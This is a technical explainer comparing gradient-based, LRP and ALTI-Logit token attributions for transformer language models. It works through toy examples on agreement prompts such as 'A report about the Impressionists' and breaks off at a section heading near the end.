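# ALTI-Logit, LRP and gradient-based attributions for language models: what each assumes, where they disagree, and how to read the conflicts

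## What a token attribution is asked to explain

Large language models write text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model uses the text so far, the prompt, to score every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with high scores are likely to come next. An attribution is a number that a method assigns to one token of the prompt for its part in one such prediction. Papers such as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) also call this number a relevance. Attributions can help with debugging. In an example from *Week 7*, a page of Bau Lab's course notes on attribution, a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". A high attribution for "cabinets" would suggest that the nearer noun led the model to choose a plural verb.

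Three families of methods compute such scores for language models, and they often disagree: gradient-based methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and ALTI-Logit. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) compares several methods on the prompt "A report about the Impressionists", which GPT-2 Small has to continue with "has" or "have". ALTI-Logit, the paper's own method, credited "report", the subject of the verb. Two gradient-based scores and a test that deletes words did not, and they also disagreed with one another. Some of this disagreement comes from the approximations inside each method, and some arises because the methods measure different things.

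### From the prompt to a logit

We treat each of the five words in the same prompt as one token. The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 3,072 in Llama-3.2-3B. These embeddings start the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every later block adds its output. The model then applies its layers in sequence, each containing an attention block and an MLP block.

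The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. In each head, every position produces three vectors from its current state: a query, a key and a value vector. The head compares the query of the reading position with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head then adds up the value vectors in those proportions. If position $t$ reads from position $j$ with weight $\alpha_{t,j}$, the output of the block at $t$ is

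$$a_t=\sum_{j\le t}\ \sum_{\text{heads}}\alpha_{t,j}\,v_j\,W_O ,$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector at $j$ and $W_O$ a learned matrix that maps the head's result back to the width of the residual stream (bias terms left out). When the last position, "Impressionists", reads from "report", a share of the value vector of "report" enters the vector from which the model will predict the verb.

The MLP block transforms each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result and multiplies by a second matrix. A normalisation step rescales the residual stream vector before it enters either block. GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Newer models such as Llama use a variant called RMSNorm and an MLP with a multiplicative gate, as Jantsch, Koh and colleagues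 (2026) describe in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. The blocks in these models still add to a residual stream in the same way.

After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with an output embedding $U_w$ for each candidate token $w$. The dot product of the two is the logit of $w$, its raw score. A last softmax turns all the logits into probabilities. Because every block only ever added to the stream, the final vector is a sum, and so is the logit. With $x^0_t$ for the embedding at the last position and $a^l_t$ and $m^l_t$ for the outputs of attention and MLP there in layer $l$, Ferrando and colleagues write it as

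$$\text{logit}_w = x^0_t\cdot U_w+\sum_{l=1}^{L}a^l_t\cdot U_w+\sum_{l=1}^{L}m^l_t\cdot U_w .$$

Suppose that in a one-layer model, the embedding adds 0.2 to the logit of "has", attention adds 2.1, and the MLP subtracts 0.8. The logit is then 1.5, the exact sum of the three contributions.

The formula leaves out a further normalisation step. In GPT-2, as *VISIT* (2023) notes, this step comes between the final vector and the output embeddings. Its divisor depends on the whole vector, so the terms do not pass through it independently. The usual remedy is to fix the divisor at its value from this run. Normalisation then becomes a fixed linear map plus a constant, and the sum is again exact for this prompt. However, the sum cannot be used to predict what would happen if one of the terms changed, because the divisor would change too. Attention weights raise the same difficulty. Once the weights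 are known, the output of attention is an exact sum over positions, but the weights themselves depend on the tokens.

A bigger gap between this formula and an attribution is that the formula has no term for "report", because all of its terms belong to the last position. An embedding at an earlier position adds nothing directly to the logit at a later one, and Jantsch and colleagues point out that it influences that logit only through the layers in between. Splitting each attention term by position helps only in the first layer. From the second layer on, the vector at the position of "report" already contains material from "A", and the vector at "Impressionists" contains material from every word before it. To score each word, a method has to trace these mixtures back through attention, normalisation and MLPs, each of which requires a rule for handling a nonlinear operation.

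### Three questions about one token

Here $f(x)$ is the logit of the predicted token on the prompt $x$. Someone who asks how much "report" mattered could mean any of the following.

A token's contribution is its share of the logit. The contributions of all tokens are supposed to sum to $f(x)$, apart from any share assigned to bias terms or other parts of the network.

Sensitivity is how much the logit would change with a small change in the token's embedding. The gradient of $f$ at that embedding measures it. The change is a tiny step in some direction, usually to a point that is not the embedding of any word.

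Leave-one-out is the change in the output when one token goes missing:

$$\text{LOO}_s=f(x)-f(x_{\neg s}),$$

where $x_{\neg s}$ is the prompt without token $s$. It takes one run of the model on the full prompt and one more for each token. Even this plain definition has variants. Ferrando and colleagues remove the token, while Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, keep its place and set its embedding to zero. Bau Lab measures the drop in probability instead of the logit. All of these feed the model something odd: "The key to the cabinets" without "key" is "The to the cabinets", and how a model behaves on that string need not say much about how it handled the original.

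A very short prompt is enough to pull the three apart. Let the prompt be "Many people", and let a toy model choose between "have" and "has". Both words point to the plural. Suppose one unit in the model adds up the plural evidence, 1 from "many" and 0.5 from "people", but its output cannot rise above 1. The score in favour of "have" is three times that output:

$$f=3\times\min(1,\ 1+0.5)=3 .$$

| Question | "Many" | "people" | Sum |
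|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, in proportion to the evidence | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Sensitivity to a small change in the evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The sensitivities are zero because the evidence is well above the ceiling, and a slight change to either word leaves it there. Removing "people" doesn't change the score, because "many" reaches the ceiling alone. Removing "many" leaves the unit with only 0.5, and the score falls to 1.5. Removing both words lowers the score by the full 3, which is more than the two leave-one-out values together. The numbers in the table are all correct, but a reader who took all three rows as measurements of "importance" would wrongly think they conflict.

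Sensitivity and leave-one-out follow from the model once someone has defined a small change or a removal, but the values in the contribution row also depend on a rule for dividing credit, which the toy model does not supply. Dividing credit in proportion to the evidence gives 2 and 1. The Shapley value from game theory adds the words one at a time and credits each with the rise it causes, averaged over both possible orders, which gives 2.25 and 0.75. Both divisions add up to 3, so requiring a correct total is not enough to choose between them. LRP and ALTI-Logit both produce contributions, but they can disagree because they divide credit differently.

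### Why "has" rather than "have"

So far $f$ was the logit of one token. That turns out to be an awkward thing to explain. A softmax compares logits only with one another, so adding 10 to every logit leaves every probability as it was. Part of what a token adds to the logit of "has" may go equally to "have", "had" and "is", and that part does nothing to settle the choice among them. What does settle it is the logit difference, the logit of the predicted token minus that of a chosen alternative, the foil. It has an exact meaning in probabilities:

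$$\text{logit}_{\text{has}}-\text{logit}_{\text{have}}=\log\frac{P(\text{has})}{P(\text{have})} .$$

A difference of 3 makes "has" about twenty times as probable as "have", whatever the rest of the vocabulary does.

Yin and Neubig applied this idea to language models and called it contrastive explanation. Their example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Explanations of "barking" alone usually give the highest score to the word just before it, "from". That is reasonable because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but the same explanation would apply to "crying" or "walking". The explanation highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" when the foil is "walking", because people want dogs to stop barking. A prediction has a separate contrastive explanation for each foil, so a score means little without its foil.

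Yin and Neubig tested the idea on 12 sets of sentence pairs from BLiMP, in which one sentence of each pair is grammatical and the other is not. They used simple rules to mark the word that decides which is correct. On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores matched the marked words better overall than single-token scores, which did not always beat random numbers. For most methods, the improvement grew with the distance between the marked word and the prediction. This fits the "barking" example, because single-token explanations assign much of the credit to the immediate neighbour, which is most misleading when the deciding word is far back.

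If a method divides both logits among the tokens by the same rule, a token's contribution to the logit difference is the difference of its contributions to the two logits. Likewise, the gradient of the difference is the difference of the gradients. This does not hold for the gradient's length, so the subtraction has to come before the length is computed. For example, if the gradients of the two logits at some token are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, both have length 1 and the lengths differ by 0, but the gradient of the difference is $(2,0)$, which has length 2.

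Attribution methods also differ in whether their scores are signed. With a logit difference, a positive score means that a token favoured the predicted token, and a negative score means that it favoured the foil. An unsigned score, such as the length of a gradient, gives only the size of the effect. In "The key to the cabinets", a signed method might give "key" a positive score for "is" over "are" and "cabinets" a negative one. An unsigned method might rank both near the top, since both words matter. Yin and Neubig left gradient length out of their user study partly because it gives no direction. Large opposite contributions can cancel when signed scores are added, so a modest logit difference may hide strong support for both the predicted token and the foil.

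### Agreement with a distracting noun

Much of the evidence about these methods comes from subject-verb agreement tasks, such as predicting the verb after "The key to the cabinets". An English verb in the present tense agrees in number with its subject, here "key". "Cabinets" is an attractor, a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, so relying on the nearest noun gives the wrong verb form. The task suits attribution because grammar supplies both the foil (the other form of the verb) and the word that should determine the verb's form (the subject).

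Arras and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind from Wikipedia sentences. Each sentence has one to four attractors between its subject and verb, all opposite to the subject in grammatical number. A parser identifies the subject, and about 28,600 sentences remain after filtering for GPT-2, which receives only the words before the verb. GPT-2 Small gives the correct verb form the higher logit in 92% of cases and Llama-3.2-3B does so in 96%, so most sentences provide a correct choice to explain.

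The word that should determine a verb's form grammatically may not be the word the model used. If a model writes "are" after "The key to the cabinets", a high score on "cabinets" points to the wrong word grammatically but quite possibly describes the model accurately. Arras and colleagues therefore score the methods only on sentences where the model got the verb right. Even then, other words can carry the same information as the subject. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two groups of BLiMP sentences from their tests because many began like "Many people have", where the model could get the plural from either word. Their example "A report about the Impressionists" has a milder form of this problem, since "A" is also singular. A method that gives some credit to "A" may be noisy, or it may be correctly showing that the model used that word.

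### Which method answers which question

Gradient-based methods measure sensitivity. The best known, Gradient×Input, multiplies the gradient by the token's embedding. The resulting scores are signed but do not generally add up to the logit. LRP measures contribution by passing the logit back layer by layer and dividing it at each step. ALTI-Logit also measures contribution, but it starts from the sum of block outputs, traces only the attention terms back to the input tokens, and leaves the MLP terms as separate entries.

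Arras and colleagues describe a trade-off. To divide the logit, LRP and ALTI-Logit have to treat parts of the network as linear, for instance by holding the divisors in the normalisation steps constant. Gradients need no such simplification, but they explain the logit's derivatives, not the logit itself. None of the three families computes leave-one-out effects, although researchers often check all three by removing words. In the toy model above, such a check would penalise a correct contribution of 1 for "people", because the score stays at 3 when the word is removed.

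## Gradient-based attributions: how the logit reacts to small changes

The gradient of a logit at a token's embedding is a vector with one entry for each coordinate of the embedding. Each entry is the rate at which the logit would rise if that coordinate rose slightly and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. Backpropagation computes these entries by applying the chain rule backwards from the logit to the embeddings. One backward pass gives the gradient at every token of the prompt, while leave-one-out needs a further run of the model for each token. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) reports that Gradient×Input took 0.017 seconds per sentence from film reviews, less than the 0.024 seconds for the prediction.

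A gradient also describes the model without simplifying it. A small change to the embedding of "report" alters the value vector at that position, the attention weights of later positions and the divisors in the normalisation steps, and the gradient includes all of these effects. LRP and ALTI-Logit treat some of these quantities as constant, so their scores depend partly on which ones are chosen.

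*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) identifies a further advantage of gradients, implementation invariance. Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same gradients, however much their inner workings differ. The paper constructs two such networks, both small, to which an early version of LRP assigns different attributions. This counts against LRP if the goal is to learn how the output reacts to the input, but someone who wants to know how one particular network arrived at its output may well want attributions that reflect its inner workings.

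Gradients also pass a basic test that some other methods fail. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues compared attributions for trained models with those for the same models with random weights. According to Bau Lab, plain gradients consistently differed between the two. Guided backpropagation, which alters the backward pass to produce cleaner images, gave similar images for both.

### One number per token

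A gradient with 768 entries is not yet a score. Let $x_s$ be the embedding of token $s$ and $g_s=\nabla_{x_s}f$ the gradient there, where $f$ is a logit or a logit difference. The gradient norm measures the size of $g_s$, usually in one of two ways:

$$\|g_s\|_1=\sum_i|g_{s,i}|,\qquad \|g_s\|_2^2=\sum_i g_{s,i}^2 .$$

The first is the L1 norm and the second the squared L2 norm, which gives large entries more weight. Arras and colleagues point out that both are additive, so the scores of the pieces of a word sum to a score for the word. Gradient×Input uses the embedding as well:

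$$R_s=g_s\cdot x_s=\sum_i g_{s,i}\,x_{s,i}.$$

Suppose the gradient at a token is $(0.5,-0.2)$. Its L1 norm is 0.7 and its squared L2 norm is 0.29, whatever the embedding. Gradient×Input is 0.8 if the embedding is $(2,1)$, −1.2 if it is $(-2,1)$, and 0 if it is $(2,5)$. Unlike the norms, Gradient×Input has a sign, but it can be zero even when the logit is quite sensitive to the token.

If $f$ were a straight-line function of the embedding, setting $x_s$ to zero would lower $f$ by exactly $g_s\cdot x_s$. Gradient×Input is therefore a linear estimate of the leave-one-out variant that zeroes a token's embedding. For a fully linear model without a constant term, the scores also sum to the output. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) accepts the product as a contribution in the linear case, but warns that if black pixels have the value 0, a black ball on a white background always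 gets a score of zero, even when the classifier has correctly recognised it. An embedding coordinate that happens to be zero has the same problem.

### When an important token has a gradient of zero

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with a network of one input:

$$f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x).$$

The output rises with $x$ up to $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, even though moving the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Gradient×Input is therefore also 0. The model for "Many people" in the previous section had the same kind of ceiling, so its sensitivities were all zero.

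A word can contribute to the logit even when its sensitivity is zero, because many functions in a transformer flatten out, including the softmax in attention. The derivative of an attention weight $p$ with respect to its own score is $p(1-p)$, so if a head gives "report" a weight of 0.99, the derivative is about 0.01. The closer the weight is to 1, the less the gradient reflects the head's selection of "report", although the gradient can still flow through the value vector.

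### Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients as a remedy. The method needs a baseline, an input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

$$\text{IG}_s=(x_s-x'_s)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{x_s}f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

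The scores then have a fixed total, a property that the paper calls completeness:

$$\sum_s\text{IG}_s=f(x)-f(x').$$

In the one-input network, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the change in the input, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the whole rise in the output. For "Many people", with no plural evidence in the baseline, the evidence reaches the ceiling two thirds of the way along the path. The gradient is 3 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so it averages 2. "Many", with evidence 1, therefore scores 2, and "people", with evidence 0.5, scores 1. Proportional division gave the same scores earlier.

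A different baseline can give very different scores. Suppose the baseline is an average embedding that carries evidence of 0.5 at both positions. Together these already reach the ceiling, so the gradient is zero along the whole path and both words score 0. Completeness still holds, because the output is 3 at both ends. The baseline sets what the input is compared with, just as a foil sets what the output is compared with. The first pair of scores explains why this prompt favours "have" more than an empty one would, and the second why it favours "have" no more than an average one.

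For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding as the baseline. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so a zero embedding represents a word with no importance, though they concede that it is not a valid input. Bau Lab lists padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as alternatives. The original paper also advises checking that the output at the baseline is near zero, since otherwise the scores do not sum to the output. For the logit difference between "has" and "have", this means the model should prefer neither word at the baseline.

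Paths other than the straight line from baseline to input also give complete scores. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among single paths, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two inputs with the same role and the same values. Averaging over several paths can satisfy the same condition and divide the credit differently. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$ with baseline zero, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit, while a Shapley division gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". In language models, points on the line are generally not embeddings of any word, which is a further difficulty. Bau Lab describes a 2024 variant, Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients, that bends the path towards real words and did better than the standard method on sentiment and question-answering tasks.

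In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over steps, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

### Why normalisation undermines Gradient×Input

Saturation affects some tokens in some prompts, but normalisation layers disturb Gradient×Input on every prompt. Let $x$ now be the final residual stream at the last position, which the model normalises and then compares with the output embeddings. The divisor contains a tiny constant, the stabiliser $\epsilon$, to prevent division by zero. If we ignore it, doubling every entry of $x$ also doubles the divisor, so the normalised vector stays the same, and so does the logit. For any positive $c$,

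$$f(cx)=f(x).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $c$, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $c$ must be zero. At $c=1$ the chain rule gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=0 .$$

The terms of this sum are the Gradient×Input scores of the entries of $x$. They sum to zero whether the logit is 2 or 20. The learned shift after normalisation can add a constant to the logit, but this constant does not depend on $x$, so it receives no score. The scores sum to zero for both GPT-2's normalisation and RMSNorm, and for logit differences as well as single logits.

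Individual Gradient×Input scores can be misleading, as a residual stream with two entries shows. RMSNorm divides by the square root of the mean square, which for $x=(1,7)$ is 5. With an output embedding of $(5,5)$, the logit is $(1\times5+7\times5)/5=8$. If we fix the divisor at 5, the entries contribute 1 and 7. The true gradient, which includes the effect on the divisor, is $(0.84,-0.12)$, so Gradient×Input gives 0.84 and −0.84. The entry that supplies most of the logit therefore gets a negative score. The gradient is correct, because raising the 7 to 7.1 increases the divisor by a slightly larger percentage than the numerator and lowers the logit by about 0.012. The mistake is to read the Gradient×Input scores as shares of the logit.

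Ali and colleagues derive the same result with the stabiliser included. If $y$ is the normalised vector and $R$ stands for Gradient×Input scores, then

$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\text{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_j R(y_j).$$

With a variance of 1 and a stabiliser of 0.00001, about one hundred-thousandth of the total survives. The paper calls this relevance collapse.

The scores total zero at the final residual stream, but the scores of the prompt's tokens can have a different total. Each block reads a normalised copy of the stream, so rescaling the stream doesn't change what the block adds to it. The total score before a block therefore equals the total after it minus the score of the block's output. If we start from zero at the final stream and apply this to each block in turn, back to the first, we find that the token scores sum to minus the combined score of all the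 block outputs, which has no fixed relation to the logit.

*XAI for Transformers* reports measurements that fit this account. Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the scores with the output on a sentiment classifier and on a transformer that recognises handwritten digits. The Gradient×Input sums did not follow the output, and on the digits they were almost anticorrelated with it. Treating the normalisation divisors and the attention weights as constants, which turns Gradient×Input into a form of LRP, brought the sums much closer to the output. Attention also multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and Gradient×Input double-counts such products. For $f=a\,v$, it gives $a\,v$ to each factor, so the scores sum to twice the output.

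Gradient×Input can still rank tokens usefully when its scores add up to the wrong total. In another test, Ali and colleagues started from a text of only "unknown" tokens and restored the real ones in order of their scores. A good ranking should raise the probability of the correct class quickly. Gradient×Input beat rankings by raw attention weights on all seven text datasets. On one set of film reviews, its area under the curve was 0.847, against 0.712 for last-layer attention and 0.664 for a random order. Holding only the attention weights constant raised it to 0.855, while holding only the normalisation divisors constant raised it to 0.907, so normalisation hurt the ranking more than the attention weights did on this dataset. However, the models were classifiers, and a text full of unknown tokens is an unusual input.

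Integrated Gradients restores the correct total in principle, but normalisation makes the integral hard to compute from a zero baseline. In the example with $x=(1,7)$ and the same stabiliser, the logit climbs from 0 to 7.98 within the first 1% of the path and is almost flat after that. A sum over 100 equal steps misses nearly all of the climb and gives a total of about 0.04 instead of 8. Token embeddings also pass through normalisation as they enter the first block, so a baseline that zeroes the whole input vector can cause a milder version of this error. It is therefore essential here to follow Sundararajan and colleagues' recommendation to compare the total with $f(x)-f(x')$ and add steps if the two differ.

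### Noisy gradients and what averaging does

Even far from any ceiling, a gradient may say little about how a function behaves over a distance that matters. Take

$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x).$$

The function $x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its gradient, $1+10\cos(1000x)$, swings between −9 and 11. At $x=1$ the gradient is about 6.6. Deep networks can behave like this because training fits their outputs and does not normally require their derivatives to vary smoothly. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivatives for a single pixel while changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. The classification stayed correct throughout, but the derivatives fluctuated strongly.

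SmoothGrad, the method they proposed, adds random noise to the input $n$ times and averages the gradients:

$$\hat g=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\delta_k),\qquad \delta_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

For the wavy function, SmoothGrad with 50 samples and a noise level of $\sigma=0.01$ reduces the typical error around the underlying slope of 1 from about 7 to about 1. Integrated Gradients from 0 to 1 also averages out the waves and gives 1.008. SmoothGrad can correct for saturation only if the noise is large enough to reach the sloping part of the function. In "Many people", a small amount of noise would leave both words with zero attribution.

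The average estimates the gradient of a blurred function, the mean of $f$ over the noise. Part of the original case for gradients was that they describe the model's response at the actual prompt, but SmoothGrad also reflects its response at nearby inputs. The user also has to choose how much noise to add. Judging by eye on an image classifier, Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, though the best level varied from image to image, and that using more than 50 samples changed little. They presented their explanation as a conjecture and allowed that scattered scores might faithfully describe what a network does.

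That caveat also matters for language models. Arras and colleagues found that gradient norm and Gradient×Input both produced very noisy heatmaps on example sentences for Llama-3.2-1B, but a heatmap alone is not enough to tell whether the noise comes from the method or the model. They left SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients out of their comparison because both need extra passes and settings. Without a known right answer, a user has no criterion for choosing SmoothGrad's noise level or Integrated Gradients' baseline.

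## Layer-wise relevance propagation: passing the logit back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the logit among the input tokens, whereas gradients describe how the logit would change with the input. LRP treats the whole logit as relevance at the output and passes it back layer by layer to the embeddings, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it contributed to the next layer during the prediction. A token's score is the sum of the relevance across the entries of its embedding. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 to score the pixels of images. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to a transformer, but only to score attention heads, so the backward pass stopped before the input.

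The main argument for LRP is that it accounts for the logit at every layer, not only at the input. A user can stop the backward pass at any layer and see which neurons (single entries of a vector inside the network) the logit came from. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) did this in *AttnLRP* with Phi-1.5, a language model that continues "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One neuron with high relevance, in the MLP block of layer 17, responds to sentences about cold temperatures. When they switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron linked to sweets, the model put ice bears among the treats of a candy store. This shows that the neurons affect the output, but not that their relevance scores are the right size. Amplifying the second neuron alone might also have had the same effect.

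LRP scores also have signs. Ali and colleagues used them to look for gender bias in a sentiment classifier, by explaining the difference between its positive and negative logits on film reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names, but names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the classifier most strongly towards positive sentiment, and "chan" and "saddam hussein" towards negative. A gradient norm has no sign, so it could not have separated these two groups.

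### Conservation and bias terms

Let $R_i^{(l)}$ be the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, with layer 0 for the embeddings and layer $L$ for the last. Conservation means that every layer has the same total:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(0)}=\sum_i R_i^{(1)}=\dots=\sum_i R_i^{(L)}=f(x).$$

LRP also aims to conserve relevance at each neuron, so that a neuron passes all the relevance it receives to its inputs. Completeness in Integrated Gradients is weaker because it fixes only the total at the input. But conservation alone does not determine the scores. A rule that divided every neuron's relevance equally among its inputs would conserve the logit, but its scores would be uninformative about the model. LRP's rules therefore also have to reflect what each operation computes.

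Bias terms are the main exception to conservation at the input. A neuron that computes $2x+1$ outputs 1 even when $x$ is zero, and that 1 doesn't come from the prompt. LRP treats the bias as an extra input neuron whose activation is always one. Relevance that reaches this neuron stays there, so the token scores sum to the logit minus the relevance of all the biases. Arras and colleagues point out that this gives programmers a test. If they set every bias to zero, the token scores must sum to the new logit, apart from any relevance that a softmax rule absorbs. Ali and colleagues found small gaps between the sums and their models' outputs, and thought biases were the likely cause.

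### Linear layers, activations and normalisation

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer happens in linear layers, which compute $z_j=\sum_i z_i w_{ij}+b_j$ from inputs $z_i$, weights $w_{ij}$ and a bias $b_j$. The epsilon rule divides the relevance of each output in proportion to the terms of this sum:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_i\,w_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j .$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero and absorbs a little relevance itself.

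A neuron with inputs 3 and 2, weights 2 and −1, and a bias of 1 outputs $6-2+1=5$. If it receives a relevance of 2.5 from the layer above, then with $\epsilon=0$ the first input gets $\tfrac65\times2.5=3$, the second $-\tfrac25\times2.5=-1$, and the bias 0.5, which sum to 2.5. The second input's score is negative because it lowered the output. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the scores shrink to 2.94, −0.98 and 0.49, and the stabiliser absorbs the remaining 0.05.

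The same rule covers the additions to the residual stream, which are linear with weights of one. In the one-layer model, where the embedding, attention and MLP contributed 0.2, 2.1 and −0.8 to a logit of 1.5, the first steps of LRP give the same three numbers. LRP then passes the 2.1 back through the attention block and the −0.8 back through the MLP block to the words.

One alternative rule for linear layers, the gamma rule, aims to reduce noise by giving extra weight to positive terms. The user chooses the factor, gamma. In the example, a gamma of 1 changes the input scores from 3 and −1 to 2.5 and −0.42, and as gamma grows the negative score shrinks to zero. Achtibat and colleagues needed the rule for image models but saw no visible noise in language models, and used the plain epsilon rule there.

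For the nonlinear function in an MLP block, LRP uses the identity rule, $R_i=R_j$, because the function has one input and one output and there is nothing to divide. In the toy model for "Many people", every sensitivity was zero because the evidence lay above a ceiling. LRP passes the full relevance of 3 through that ceiling. The sum that feeds the ceiling is linear, so the epsilon rule divides the 3 in the ratio of 1 to 0.5, giving "many" 2 and "people" 1. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores, but LRP needs neither a baseline nor a path.

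LRP treats the divisor in normalisation as a constant, as Ali and colleagues proposed, so the scores no longer sum to zero as they do with Gradient×Input. It then applies the epsilon rule to the remaining linear operation and treats the learned shift in GPT-2's normalisation as a bias.

Achtibat and colleagues derive the rule of treating the divisor as constant by approximating normalisation with a straight line around zero and assigning any approximation error to the one remaining input. The derivation supports the rule less than it seems to, because with a single input any slope would give the same result. The better, practical argument is that a divisor shared by all entries has to receive either no relevance or some arbitrary part of it, and leaving it out preserves the total.

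### Attention weight times value

An attention head multiplies each value vector by an attention weight, and both factors depend on the prompt. Applying the epsilon rule to each factor in turn would credit the whole product twice, as Gradient×Input does. Two variants of LRP avoid this in different ways.

Fixed-attention LRP, from Ali and colleagues, treats the attention weight as a constant and assigns all the relevance to the value vector. It can therefore show which words supplied the content that a head moved, but it assigns no relevance to the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends. Researchers had earlier used the same rule for gates in recurrent networks, where one factor controls how much of the other gets through.

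AttnLRP, from Achtibat and colleagues, gives half of the relevance to the weight and half to the value:

$$z=a\,v\quad\Rightarrow\quad R_a=R_v=\tfrac12R_z .$$

Each factor receives half of the product's relevance, whatever the sizes of the two factors. This split follows from the Shapley value with a baseline of zero. The product is zero if either factor is zero, so both are equally necessary. In a product of $N$ factors, each receives $1/N$ of the relevance. The rule also applies to the products in gated MLPs such as Llama's.

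Suppose that a head at the last position of "A report about the Impressionists" reads from two words only. It gives "report" a weight of 0.75 and "Impressionists" itself a weight of 0.25. Each value vector has a single entry, 4 for "report" and −4 for "Impressionists". If the head's output is the whole logit difference between "has" and "have", then

$$f=0.75\times4+0.25\times(-4)=2 .$$

Fixed-attention LRP assigns a relevance of 3 to the value of "report" and −1 to the value of "Impressionists". AttnLRP splits each amount equally between the value and its attention weight, so "report" gets 1.5 for each and "Impressionists" gets −0.5 for each. It must then propagate the weights' relevance back through the softmax.

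### Why the softmax rule loses or adds relevance

The softmax turns attention scores $x_i$ into weights $s_i$. Achtibat and colleagues approximate it by a straight line around the actual scores, which leads to the rule

$$R_{x_i}=x_i\Big(R_{s_i}-s_i\sum_j R_{s_j}\Big).$$

In the example, the softmax turns the scores 1.10 and 0 into the weights 0.75 and 0.25. The weights have relevances of 1.5 and $-0.5$, which sum to 1. The score for "report" receives $1.10\times(1.5-0.75)=0.82$, and the other score receives 0 because its value is 0. The softmax therefore absorbs the remaining $1-0.82=0.18$.

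The rule does not conserve relevance because the softmax still gives each word a weight of $1/N$ when all $N$ scores are zero. Achtibat and colleagues compare this nonzero output to a hidden bias, and argue that it should keep its share of the relevance, as ordinary biases do. When the scores are equal, the head averages over the words without favoring any, so all the relevance of the weights stays in the hidden bias.

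Calling this a bias that absorbs relevance is slightly misleading, because its share can be negative. If the value of "Impressionists" is −11 instead of −4, the head outputs only 0.25. The weights then have a total relevance of 0.125, but the rule passes about 1.5 to the scores, so the bias's share is negative. For a head like this one, the scores receive half of the covariance between scores and values, with the attention weights as probabilities. This amount depends on how much the choice of word mattered and has no fixed relation to the relevance that reached the weights.

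The rule also divides relevance among the keys partly by the absolute level of the attention scores, which has no effect on the prediction. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the relevance of the scores changes from 0.82 and 0 to 1.57 and −0.75, although the sum is still 0.82.

Saturation also affects LRP. When a head puts all its weight on one word, the bracket in the softmax rule is zero, so the attention scores receive no relevance. The word still receives some, because the other half of the relevance goes through the value vector.

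Earlier adaptations of LRP forced the softmax to conserve relevance, either with the identity rule or by spreading the hidden bias evenly over the scores. Both methods can assign relevance to a score of exactly zero, such as the second score in the example. The next step backwards divides by that score, which produces extremely large values. Achtibat and colleagues computed token relevances for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on a question about Mount Everest. The versions that forced conservation produced values up to about $10^{15}$ and heatmaps that looked like random noise, while AttnLRP and fixed-attention LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

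Each attention score is a scaled product of a query and a key, so AttnLRP halves its relevance again. In the example, the score's 0.82 is split equally between the key of "report" and the query of "Impressionists", the reading position, so each gets 0.41. If only bias-free linear layers lie between these vectors and the embeddings, "report" ends up with 1.91 and "Impressionists" with −0.09, compared with 3 and −1 under fixed-attention LRP. "Report" is the main support for "has" in both variants, but "Impressionists" scores close to zero under AttnLRP because it supplied the query that matched the key of "report". Both results depend on the propagation rules as well as the model. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP scores with the effect of removing a token.

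### LRP as a modified gradient

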